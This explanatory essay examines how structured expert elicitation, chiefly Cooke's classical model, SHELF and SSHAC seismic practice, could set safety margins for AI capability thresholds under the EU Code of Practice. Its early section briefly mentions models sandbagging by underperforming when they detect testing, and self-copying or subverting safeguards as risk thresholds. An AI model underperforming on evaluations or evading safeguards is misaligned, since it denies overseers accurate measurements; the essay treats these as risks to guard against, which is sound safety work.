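# Using structured expert judgment to set safety margins for AI capabilities

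## What a safety margin for AI has to cover, and why experts are asked

A safety margin for an AI system is the gap between the level of capability at which a developer or regulator takes protective action and the level at which they expect serious harm. Developers of the most advanced models test them for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and many state a level of ability, called a capability threshold, at which they will require stronger safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that sixteen AI companies committed at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to defining thresholds for intolerable risk, and that published company frameworks mostly express those thresholds as capabilities. Nobody has a tested method for deciding how wide the margin should be. One substitute is to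 ask experts for probabilities under strict rules and derive the margin from their answers.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks. It has set its threshold at 60 solved tasks because it believes a model that capable would let a mediocre criminal group shut down a hospital's computers. The model solves 40. The developer has to decide whether a gap of 20 tasks is enough to release the model with its present safeguards, or whether stronger ones should already be in place. Because this threshold is set at the level where the developer expects harm, the whole safety margin has to lie below it. A more cautious developer might build the margin into the threshold by setting it at 45. Both developers have to justify the distance between the score at which they act and the score at which they expect harm.

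### What can use up the distance

Capability growth is the rise in what AI systems can do over a stated period, through new models or better use of existing ones. A model that solves 40 tasks when tested may solve more six months later, with no change to the model itself, because users have connected it to better tools or given it more computing time per task.

The figure of 40 may also understate what the AI system could do on the day it was tested. One reason could be under-elicitation, which means testing a system in a way that fails to bring out its full ability. Evaluators who had two weeks and a simple set of instructions may have missed what an attacker would find in three months. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging.

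Whether a hospital is in danger at a score of 60 depends on uplift, the change in what a person or group can achieve with an AI system compared with the best alternative without it. A score of 60 may add little to the danger if the criminals could do as well with a search engine and freely available software. But serious harm may begin at 40 if the tasks the model already solves are the ones that used to stop such groups. The safeguards the developer relies on below the threshold may also fail once people try to defeat them.

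A capability model would settle much of this. The term here means a tested quantitative relation that predicts an AI system's abilities, or their effects, from measurable inputs. The developer needs it to predict the system's ability at a later date from today's test score, and the harm that would result from that ability.

### Why an engineer can calculate the margin

Structural engineers have such a model. To design a floor beam, they start from measured weights of people and furniture and use equations to calculate the stress at each point of the beam. Laboratories have loaded specimens of the same steel until they broke, so engineers also know the breaking stress and how much it varies between specimens. Structural codes commonly start from a low quantile of those test results, often the 5% quantile. A quantile is a value below which the unknown quantity falls with a stated probability,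 so about one specimen in twenty breaks below the 5% quantile. The codes then reduce this value by a fixed factor to allow for errors in the equations and on the building site. The fixed factor is partly convention, but it is also supported by a long record of which buildings stood and which fell, and an engineer who distrusts it can break more beams to check it.

An AI developer has no equivalent of the breaking test, because the failure in question is the harm itself. Parts of the first step do exist. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to quantities such as its size or the computing power used to train it. But no validated relation connects a predicted benchmark score to what a criminal group will manage to do in a real hospital network. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and find no consensus on how to estimate the likelihood or severity of the outcomes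 that matter. They still see why companies prefer capability thresholds, because risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad plausible range and no clear cutoff.

The remaining uncertainty comes partly from chance (aleatory uncertainty) and partly from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Chance is involved when the same model solves a given task in, say, six attempts out of ten, and it partly determines whether a capable group attacks a hospital this year. An example of ignorance is that nobody knows how many tasks the model could already solve with the best available tools. Further testing reduces ignorance. It can measure the six-in-ten success rate more exactly, but it can't predict whether the next attempt will succeed. For steel, the chance variation is well measured and little ignorance is left. For AI, ignorance is the larger part, so the margin has to be wider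 now, but better tests could narrow it later.

Raman and colleagues offer a statistical rule for part of the problem. A developer can run an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, and then check whether the average uplift is below the threshold. A stricter developer would require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below it. If the threshold were an uplift of 20 percentage points and a study found 10, with an interval from 0 to 25, the model would pass the first check but fail the stricter one. Raman and colleagues would then want a larger sample. This is a sound way to treat sampling error, but the interval doesn't account for abilities that the study failed to bring out or for what the model's successor will be able to do.

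### What European rules require

The most explicit official demand for a margin comes from the European Union. Its AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. In July 2025, independent experts appointed by the European Commission completed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which describes one way to meet those duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its chapter on safety and security.

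Measure 4.1 of that chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces in full, deals with the decision whether a model's risks are acceptable. Signatories define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they judge the model against these tiers they must incorporate a safety margin, and the margin has to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties under three headings:

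| What the margin must take into account | Examples in Measure 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | Capability improvements after the assessment |
| The risk assessment itself | Under-elicitation; the historical accuracy of similar assessments |
| Effectiveness of safety and security measures | People or models circumventing, deactivating or subverting them |

Signatories must cover the headings. The entries on the right are only examples, although it is hard to see how a provider could cover the headings without them. The unusual item is historical accuracy, which covers how often similar assessments turned out right in the past. A provider can only report this if somebody recorded those assessments in a form that could be checked against what happened.

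Measure 4.1 gives no formula for the margin and specifies no quantile, minimum distance or period over which to project capability growth. The margin must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, but this definition does not set a size. Other provisions hint at a suitable period. Providers must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months and reassess their whole safety framework at least every twelve. A margin that did not cover growth until the next scheduled review of the model would be difficult to defend.

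Measures 3.1 and 1.1 let providers draw on expert judgment, but neither specifies who counts as an expert, how to question the panel, or what to do when its members disagree. Measure 3.1 lists ways to gather information that does not depend on a particular model, including forecasts of general trends and "expert interviews and/or panels". Measure 1.1 has providers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached. They may state the estimate as a probability distribution and may use surveys and aggregate forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants at a meeting of the signatories' taskforce considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry-wide view.

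The Code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the Act. The Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 signatories in February 2026, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including through fines. It sent its first formal requests for information that month, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Code is likely to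 change, since the Commission expects the AI Office to review it at least every two years.

Enforcement does not settle how large the margin should be. Providers must give the AI Office details of the margins they used and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. Officials can therefore read each company's reasoning, but comparing it across companies is harder. On biological risk, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes the broader complaint that providers decide by their own criteria what counts as safe and when they may stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. A margin is one such decision, so two companies with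 identical test results could choose very different margins and both call them appropriate.

### Halfway to an expert

Raman and colleagues, writing for a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a more quantitative margin. They note that Anthropic had defined its red line for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities by reference to human expertise, and they advise staying well below the level of a human expert, for example by setting the threshold halfway to it. They recommend this most strongly for models whose weights (the model's numerical parameters) the developer intends to publish. Once the weights are published, the developer can't withdraw them as it could a model that runs only on its own servers, and anyone who has them can train the safeguards away.

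Raman and colleagues apply the same thinking elsewhere. If the red line for autonomy is a model that can copy itself, they would set the threshold several levels earlier. For some risks they would also give no credit for safeguards, because they considered virtually all safeguards unreliable when they wrote in early 2025. That is stricter than Measure 4.1, which lets a provider count its safeguards as long as the margin allows for their failure. But they don't want a threshold so low that any detectable uplift crosses it, since a company would then have a reason not to look carefully for uplift.

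This rule of thumb is simple and errs in the direction its proponents intend, but "halfway" needs a scale. If human experts solve 80 of the 100 hacking tasks, halfway is 40, which is the score of the model in the example. If the tasks get much harder towards the end, a model that solves 40 may be far from expert ability, but if one new tool would let it solve the next 30, it may be only weeks away. The risk over the next six months therefore differs between these cases, even though the model is halfway in both.

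### The argument for asking experts

People who study these models have views about which of those cases is more likely, and a developer can collect those views as probabilities through a formal procedure called expert elicitation. The full phrase matters because AI researchers also use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's abilities, as in "under-elicitation". Structured expert judgment is expert elicitation with fixed rules for choosing, questioning, documenting and combining the experts. Raman and colleagues remark that subjective probabilities could help to capture the uncertainty while there is no agreed method for estimating likelihoods.

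For the hacking example, the developer might ask each member of a panel how many of the 100 tasks this model will be able to solve six months from now, when used by a criminal group with the best tools then available. This is a target question, meaning one whose answer the developer needs for the decision but nobody yet knows. An expert replies with quantiles, say 42 at 5%, 50 at 50% and 66 at 95%. She thinks the true figure is as likely to be above 50 as below it, and has a 5% chance of being above 66. Her answer covers both growth and under-elicitation. It also implies a chance of more than 5% that within six months the model will pass 60, the level at which the developer expects serious harm. Whether 60 is the right level is a separate target question, about uplift, which the panel would also have to answer.

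The argument for letting such answers do the work of a capability model has four premises.

1. Experts can record their uncertainty as probability distributions, and others can test or scrutinise what they record. Cooke's classical model tests experts by scoring them on questions with known answers, and the SSHAC process, which comes from the study of earthquake risk to nuclear plants, relies on documented challenge by other specialists.
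2. A stated rule can turn a distribution into a margin. A developer might, for instance, commit itself in advance to act as soon as the panel gives more than a 5% chance of reaching the harmful level before the next assessment.
3. Experts' distributions on AI contain the true values about as often as the experts claim. If they give 90% ranges for a hundred quantities, roughly ninety of the true values fall inside.
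4. Performance on answerable questions says something about performance on unanswerable ones. The answerable ones are called seed questions, and their answers are already known to the people who run the exercise or will become known soon enough to score the experts. The premise is that an expert who does well on them also deserves more trust on the target questions, including those about harms that have never happened.

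## How Cooke's classical model scores and combines experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model. It is called "classical" because its main score comes from classical statistical testing. The analyst turns each expert's score on the seed questions into a weight, then uses the weights to combine the experts' distributions for the target questions. This method is called performance weighting, and the usual alternative is equal weighting, in which every expert counts the same. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) sets out the whole procedure.

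### Choosing the experts and the questions

Analysts can find candidates in the research literature and by asking senior people in the field. Eminence is a poor guide to how much weight each expert should get. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched their years of experience and publication records but not their performance on questions with known answers. Cooke and Goossens therefore want analysts to treat all panel members alike until they have been scored. They also want the experts and the client to commit to the method before anyone knows the result, so that nobody can reject it merely because they dislike the answer.

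Seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. Doing well on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, doesn't predict how well an expert will do in her own subject. The best seeds are about something that nobody knows yet but that a forthcoming report will soon reveal. Failing that, analysts use unpublished data about the past. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that had 13 seeds, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006. Government reports supplied the answers after the interviews. Many of the 41 target questions were about what the same figures would have been if ships had never brought invasive species into the lakes, which can't be observed.

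Poorly chosen seeds can make the results unreliable. In an early study of space debris, the analysts asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in individual years between 1961 and 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied almost at random. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, add that seeds should have exactly the same format as the targets, since skill at one kind of estimate may not transfer to another.

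In an interview or a workshop, and after some practice, each expert states their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question. Cooke and Goossens advise against sessions longer than half a day, because fatigue sets in after two hours. Most of the studies they reviewed took one to three person-months.

### The calibration score

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true values should fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between the median and her 95% quantile, and 5% above it. These expected shares are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Once the analyst has the true values for N seeds, he counts how many fell into each bin and divides by N to get the observed shares, s. He then measures how far s is from p with a quantity called relative information:

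I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ), summed over the four bins

This is zero when the observed shares equal the expected ones, and it grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. If the true values really do fall into the bins independently with probabilities p, then 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (four bins, minus one because the shares must add up to 1). The calibration score is the upper tail of that distribution:

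C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s, p))

C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss at least this badly by chance. Analysts use it as a measure of performance and don't reject experts for falling below a conventional significance level. The calculation treats the seeds as independent, which is wrong if one mistaken assumption spoils several of an expert's answers.

Take two experts who have each answered ten seeds. For expert A, the numbers of true values in the four bins are 1, 4, 4 and 1. For expert B they are 3, 2, 1 and 4, so seven of the ten true values lie outside ranges that should have caught nine. The sums are:

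- A: I = 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044. Then 2N·I = 0.888 and C = 0.83.
- B: I = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) = 0.538 − 0.162 − 0.150 + 0.832 = 1.057. Then 2N·I = 21.13 and C = 0.0001.

A's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten seeds, as Hanea and Nane point out, because a perfect fit would require half a true value in each outer bin. By the definition of the score, A should get 1, since every possible set of ten results fits at least as badly as hers. She gets less because the chi-square formula is only a rough approximation with so few seeds.

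### The information score

An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful. The information score therefore measures how concentrated her distributions are. Since she gives only three points of each distribution, the analyst spreads the probability evenly within each bin. He then compares the result with a background measure, which represents knowing only the range of possible values. The background is usually uniform over that range, or uniform on a logarithmic scale if the answers span several orders of magnitude.

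The outer bins need end points, so the analyst must also set what Cooke calls the intrinsic range. The standard rule takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles, and the true value if known, and extends it by 10% of its length at each end. For a percentage, the analyst can use 0 to 100 instead. With a uniform background, the information in one answer is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the fraction of the range that bin i covers. An expert's information score is the average of these values over the seeds.

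Suppose A is the panel member who thought the hacking model would solve 50 of the 100 tasks in six months, with 5% and 95% quantiles of 42 and 66. B gives 54, 55 and 56 for the same three quantiles. On a range from 0 to 100, A's four bins cover 0.42, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.34 of the range, which gives her an information value of 1.04. B's is 3.20. His 90% range is twelve times narrower than hers, but his information value is only about three times as high because it depends on the logarithm of the bin widths. Each further tenfold narrowing would add only about 2.

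### From scores to a single distribution

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off, α:

w = C × information if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

If A's and B's answers to the seeds were as wide as their answers about the hacking model, their weights before any cut-off would be:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
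| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0001 |
| Information (range 0 to 100) | 1.04 | 3.20 |
| Product of the two | 0.86 | 0.0003 |
| Share of the weight | 99.96% | 0.04% |

B can't make up for his poor calibration by being more precise. To match A he would need an information score of about 8,700, which means narrowing his intervals by a factor of ten more than 4,000 times. Choosing a different range wouldn't give him much weight either. If these two were the whole panel, the standard rule would give a range from 39.6 to 68.4. B's information on that range is 29 times A's, but he would still get only about 0.3% of the weight.

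The cut-off gives experts an incentive to be honest. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) proves that with a cut-off the weights are, in the long run, a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that an expert maximizes her expected weight only by stating what she really believes. The proof requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value. The analyst tries different values, scores each resulting combination on the seeds as another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. This step often removes most of the panel. An unrestricted search for the best-scoring weights might do even better on the seeds, but Cooke and Goossens found that weights from such a search generally didn't reflect how the individual experts had performed.

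Finally, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions for each target question:

f(x) = Σ wₑ fₑ(x) / Σ wₑ, summed over the experts e

In the hacking example, equal weights would give a 13% chance that the model solves more than 60 tasks. Performance weights would give 22%, which is A's own estimate. In a common variant called item weights, the analyst uses each expert's information score for each question separately, so an expert counts for less on questions where she gave a wide range.

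The analyst has to average the experts' probabilities, not their quantiles, although averaging quantiles is easier and common. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert with a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another with a 90% range of 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both experts' ranges plausible.

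### How the experts and the combinations have scored

By 2006, analysts had run 45 panels with seed questions for paying clients, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes. Cooke and Goossens made the data available to other researchers as the TU Delft database, which contains more than 67,000 individual distributions from 521 experts. In 27 of the 45 panels, the performance-weighted combination scored higher on the product of calibration and information than both the equal-weighted combination and the best single expert. In another 15, the best expert received all the weight, so the performance-weighted combination was identical to that expert's distributions. Equal weighting scored highest in only one panel. Cooke and Goossens also report that in one panel, on the movement of radioactive material through soil, all four experts and every combination of them scored badly. The best explanation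 they could find was the small number of experts and bad luck.

Among the 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, Colson and Cooke count only 87 of 320 experts with a calibration score above 0.05. About a third scored below 0.0001, as B did. Hanea and Nane report a similar result for the older studies, where 73% of experts scored below 0.05. These were established specialists answering questions from their own fields. In the Great Lakes study, nine experts had calibration scores from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. The equal-weighted combination scored 0.044, while the performance-weighted one, which used only two of the experts, scored 0.93. Both gave similar medians, but the equal-weighted 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

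That is a good reason to test experts, but it is weaker evidence for performance weights, because the analysts scored the combinations on the same seed questions they had used to calculate the weights.

### Clemen's objection and the out-of-sample tests

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen argued that a weighting scheme will look good on the questions used to tune it, so the client needs to know how it does on others. The answers to the target questions seldom become known, so Clemen used the seed questions instead. He removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the remaining seeds, and used them to predict the one he had removed. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies he looked at, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later applied the same technique to more studies in two analyses, and found a significant advantage for performance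 weighting in one but not in the other.

Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting, using a coin as an example. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, and their combined probability is 0.5. If one tail is removed, the first expert seems to have done four times as well, and the combined probability rises to 0.68 for heads and falls to 0.32 for the missing tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always shift towards the expert who is wrong about the missing toss. Over ten tosses, this reduces the likelihood of the results to about a hundredth of what it is when no tosses are removed. The bias is real, but the example is extreme because equal weighting happens to give exactly the right answer, and it doesn't show how much the bias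 mattered in Clemen's 14 studies.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) removed more seeds at once. For each of the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, they calculated weights from 80% of the seeds, scored the resulting combination on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten seeds has 45 such splits. Performance weighting had a higher average product of calibration and information than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance weighting doing better in at least 26 studies would be about 0.001.

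Performance weighting typically scored 1.44 times as high as equal weighting across the 33 studies, but the ratio varied widely. It scored twice as high in a study of biological agents that terrorists might use, and less than half as high in a study of surgical procedures. In the surgical study, it had scored higher than equal weighting when Colson and Cooke scored it on all the seeds together.

Performance weighting won these comparisons because it was more precise, although it was slightly worse calibrated. Its information score was about double that of equal weighting, while its calibration score on the held-back seeds was only about three quarters as high. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies and found the same pattern. Performance weighting won in 42 of them, and its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. They consider the loss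 of calibration small relative to the gain in information, since a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5 and doubling the information corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. That trade is fair for most purposes, but less obviously so for a safety margin, where a range that stops too low can do more damage than one that is too wide.

Cooke co-wrote both of these tests, and tests using other people's programs have produced less favourable results. He found large discrepancies between the published scores and those Lin and Cheng used, and he couldn't match six of their 28 studies to the database. The 2017 test used a program by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, the only program whose users had checked it against the method's standard software. Cooke may well be right about the errors, but a replication by an independent group with a checked program would be more convincing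 than another count by his own group.

### Whether some experts are really better

Performance weighting makes sense only if the differences between experts are more than luck. An expert might do badly because she was tired or because the seed questions happened not to suit her. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took each of the 49 panels and, for every seed question, randomly assigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts. They repeated this 1,000 times per panel. If luck explained everything, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones.

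In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance would have produced two or three such panels. The average is higher in real panels because the score falls so steeply with each extra miss that a few good experts among many bad ones have a higher average than a panel of mediocre experts. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might still explain the results in about a fifth of the panels.

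This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least across one set of seeds. Even so, ten seeds may be too few to show which experts are best, and equal weights could then still do better on new questions. It therefore does not follow, as Cooke and colleagues argue, that anyone who thinks equal weighting is at least as good must also believe that experts differ only by luck.

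### Errors of the medians

Combining the experts' distributions can help even a client who wants only a single best estimate. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing one for 570 seed questions. The simplest, averaging the experts' medians, typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those of the median of the equal-weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as those of the median under item weights. On one question, about how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533. The true number was 200, and the medians of both combined distributions were close to it.

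Cooke and colleagues describe these ratios as improvements of 46% and 65%, but a ratio of 1.65 means that the errors were about 39% smaller. Most of that gain comes from combining whole distributions. Going from equal weights to item weights reduces the typical error by only about another 12%, and this comparison appears to use the same seeds that determined the weights. If an AI developer could make only one improvement over collecting best guesses, it should ask for full distributions and combine them properly, even with equal weights.

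### Few seeds and steep weights

Most of the studies from 2006 to 2015 used ten seeds. Hanea and Nane show that an analyst can learn little from ten seeds about two fairly good experts. They construct a pair who give identical 90% ranges for all ten. In principle nine of the ranges should contain the true value, and eight do. The experts differ only in four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the lower bin. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into differences of this size, though a score far below 0.05 indicates poor calibration. They recommend at least 15 seeds for a study with up to 35 target questions.

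The weights nevertheless depend on such differences, and small changes in the seeds can change the weights greatly. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of office rents in which one of five experts, a portfolio manager, received all the weight. When they removed the 16 seeds one at a time, 8 of the removals changed the combined distribution about as much as the experts differed from one another. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received weight at least once, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0 to 1.

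In response to the complaint that most of the panel gets zero weight, Cooke and Goossens argue that a zero weight doesn't make an expert worthless. Other members have already contributed what she knows, and her answers show how the result would change if a favoured expert had been absent. This explains why a small subset of experts can be enough, but not why the analyst should trust the particular subset selected using ten seed questions. Cooke and colleagues partly accept this criticism, writing that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any specific set of weights. Cooke and Goossens also see no scientific objection to equal weighting when the resulting combination is acceptably calibrated, and Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might choose it when performance weighting does worse in that study's out-of-sample test. A developer using this method to set a safety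 margin could publish both the performance-weighted and equal-weighted combinations, and a large gap between them would be a reason for caution.

### Judging the method by its own scores

Performance weights are chosen to maximise the product of calibration and information, and the out-of-sample tests compare the methods on that same product, which equal weighting is not designed to maximise. Doubling the information score also raises the product as much as doubling the calibration score, but a particular client may not value the two equally.

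The small test sets make this worse. When a study has ten seed questions, each test uses only two. An expert's calibration score on two questions can't fall below about 0.007, however overconfident he is, whereas ten questions were enough to bring B's score down to 0.0001. Calibration therefore has less influence on the result than it would in a full study, and information has more. Colson and Cooke reply, correctly, that the loss of statistical power affects both combinations equally, but a test that is weak at detecting overconfidence still favours whichever combination has the narrower ranges.

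Performance weighting also does better on a measure that plays no part in the weights, which is the best reply to the objection that it wins only on the measure used to set them. Eggstaff and colleagues compared how close each combination's median was to the true value in 75 million out-of-sample predictions from the older studies, and performance weighting was closer in 74% of them. The predictions overlap heavily, so the number of independent tests is far smaller than 75 million, and a good median doesn't guarantee a good 95% quantile.

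Other critics would score each answer separately with an established rule, such as the Brier score that weather forecasters use, and add up the results. Cooke objects that an expert who gives heads a probability of one half gets the same total whether a coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or 100 times. We therefore can't tell from the total alone whether she is well calibrated. The total can still help compare experts, because a rival who had expected mostly heads would score better than her in the second case.

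### Agreement through discussion

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, does not use seed questions or weights. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it as a protocol for reaching an agreed distribution. Each expert first makes her own judgments in private. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers and leads a discussion of why they differ. Finally, the group agrees on one distribution, which should represent what a rational and impartial observer would think after hearing the discussion. It need not match any member's personal beliefs.

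Discussion lets experts share what they know, which no weighting formula can do. If one member of an AI panel knows of a new tool that would let the hacking model solve another 30 tasks, she can tell the others, and they can take it into account. With weights alone, her knowledge counts only in proportion to her score on the seed questions. The discussion also concerns the target question itself, so nobody has to assume that skill on the seed questions carries over to it.

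The disadvantage is that nothing tests the result. Hanea and Nane warn that group discussion can let dominant personalities and group biases shape the answers. Cooke and Goossens object to making agreement a goal at all, because scientists reach agreement through evidence and a meeting can't replace that. A skilled facilitator can reduce a forceful member's influence, but readers can't tell from the final distribution whether the facilitator succeeded.

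The two approaches overlap. Experts in a classical-model workshop may also discuss the issues before they answer privately, and a SHELF facilitator could ask a group for distributions on a few seed questions and score those distributions. The cross-validation studies don't show which approach is better, because they compare performance weighting with other formulas and not with distributions that a group has agreed on.

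The choice depends mainly on whether relevant seed questions exist. Cooke and Goossens say that without them, an analyst should give up the goal of a tested combination and choose another. One alternative they name is a census, which sets out the range of views in an expert community. They give the American guidance on earthquake hazards at nuclear plants as an example.

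## How nuclear seismic studies use experts without scoring them

The owner of a nuclear plant needs to know how hard the ground might shake at the site, even in earthquakes so rare that nobody has recorded one nearby. In 1997 a seven-member group called the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published guidance on using experts to estimate this. Experts in a SSHAC study must justify their assumptions to other specialists while an independent panel watches. They don't answer seed questions, and nobody weights them by their past accuracy.

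### What the analysis calculates

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates the yearly chance that ground motion at a site will exceed each of a series of levels. Engineers often express the motion as an acceleration, in fractions of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, set out the calculation. The analyst divides the surrounding region into sources, such as a fault, or an area where an earthquake is equally likely to start at any point. For each source, he estimates the average yearly number of earthquakes above a minimum magnitude, such as 5, and calls it ν. He also estimates how often each magnitude m and each distance r from the site occurs among them. A ground-motion model then gives the chance that an earthquake of that magnitude and distance will shake the site harder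 than a chosen level, a. The yearly rate of shaking above a is:

λ(a) = Σ ν ∫∫ P(A > a | m, r) f(m) f(r | m) dr dm, summed over the sources

Here A is the shaking at the site. Its logarithm follows a normal distribution whose mean rises with magnitude and falls with distance. If earthquakes occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one exceedance in t years is 1 − exp(−λt).

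Suppose one source produces an earthquake above magnitude 5 every 50 years on average, so ν is 0.02, and 1% of these earthquakes shake the site harder than 0.3 g. Shaking that strong then occurs at a rate of 0.0002 per year, or once in 5,000 years on average, and the chance of it over 40 years is 0.8%. This figure accounts only for the randomness of earthquakes. Seismologists may also disagree about ν and about which ground-motion model to use, and that disagreement reflects ignorance.

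### A small logic tree

Analysts represent the ignorance with a logic tree, in which each branch is one possible answer to a question and carries a weight. The weights at each fork add up to 1. Take an invented site with one source. The team gives a weight of 0.7 to a rate of 0.005 earthquakes a year and 0.3 to a rate of 0.02. It gives ground-motion model X a weight of 0.8 and model Y a weight of 0.2. Under X, 1% of the earthquakes exceed 0.3 g at the site, and under Y, 10% do. The tree has four paths:

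| Earthquakes a year | Model | Weight of the path | Yearly rate above 0.3 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | X | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.00005 |
| 0.02 | X | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.0002 |
| 0.005 | Y | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.0005 |
| 0.02 | Y | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.002 |

The weighted mean of the four rates is 0.000266, about once in 3,800 years. The median is 0.00005, or once in 20,000 years. The path at the bottom has a weight of 6% but contributes 45% of the mean. If another team examined the same site and rejected model Y, its mean would be 0.000095, little more than a third as high, while its median would be the same. A real study has far more branches and repeats the calculation for many levels of shaking.

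The division between chance and ignorance is partly a matter of choice. Budnitz and colleagues report Daniele Veneziano's objection that the division is ambiguous for geological hazards and that decisions depend only on the total uncertainty. They accept that no rule can fix the division in advance, but defend it because it makes analysts question each assumption. In their example, a study of the Peach Bottom 2 reactor, experts assigned probabilities to five pressures at which the containment building might fail. The reviewers each interpreted the question somewhat differently, and they debated whether the building had one true failure pressure or whether the pressure varied by chance. The group judged the chance variation to be generally small and dropped it from the analysis. A panel estimating how many hacking tasks an AI model "can" solve could easily need the same debate.

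### Two studies that disagreed

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its staff questioned experts individually about earthquake sources and ground motion, then combined their answers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, covered most of the same sites. It organised geoscientists into teams to describe the sources, but its own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

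The two studies' mean hazards differed significantly for most sites, although their medians were much closer. The toy tree shows one way this can happen. The disagreement had consequences for policy, and several follow-up studies did not fully explain it. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI therefore set up the SSHAC in 1993. Some sponsors and participants wanted it to resolve the differences between the two studies, but the committee chose to write guidance for future studies.

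Budnitz and colleagues concluded that nuclear seismic studies differ mainly because of their procedures, and less because of the earth science. The sponsors warned that rigid equal weighting can let one outlying expert drive the result. To prevent this, the committee recommended that experts examine one another's reasoning, after which equal weights would usually be acceptable. It allowed unequal weights in rare cases, but the study's leader would set them by judgment, without the seed questions that Cooke's performance weighting needs.

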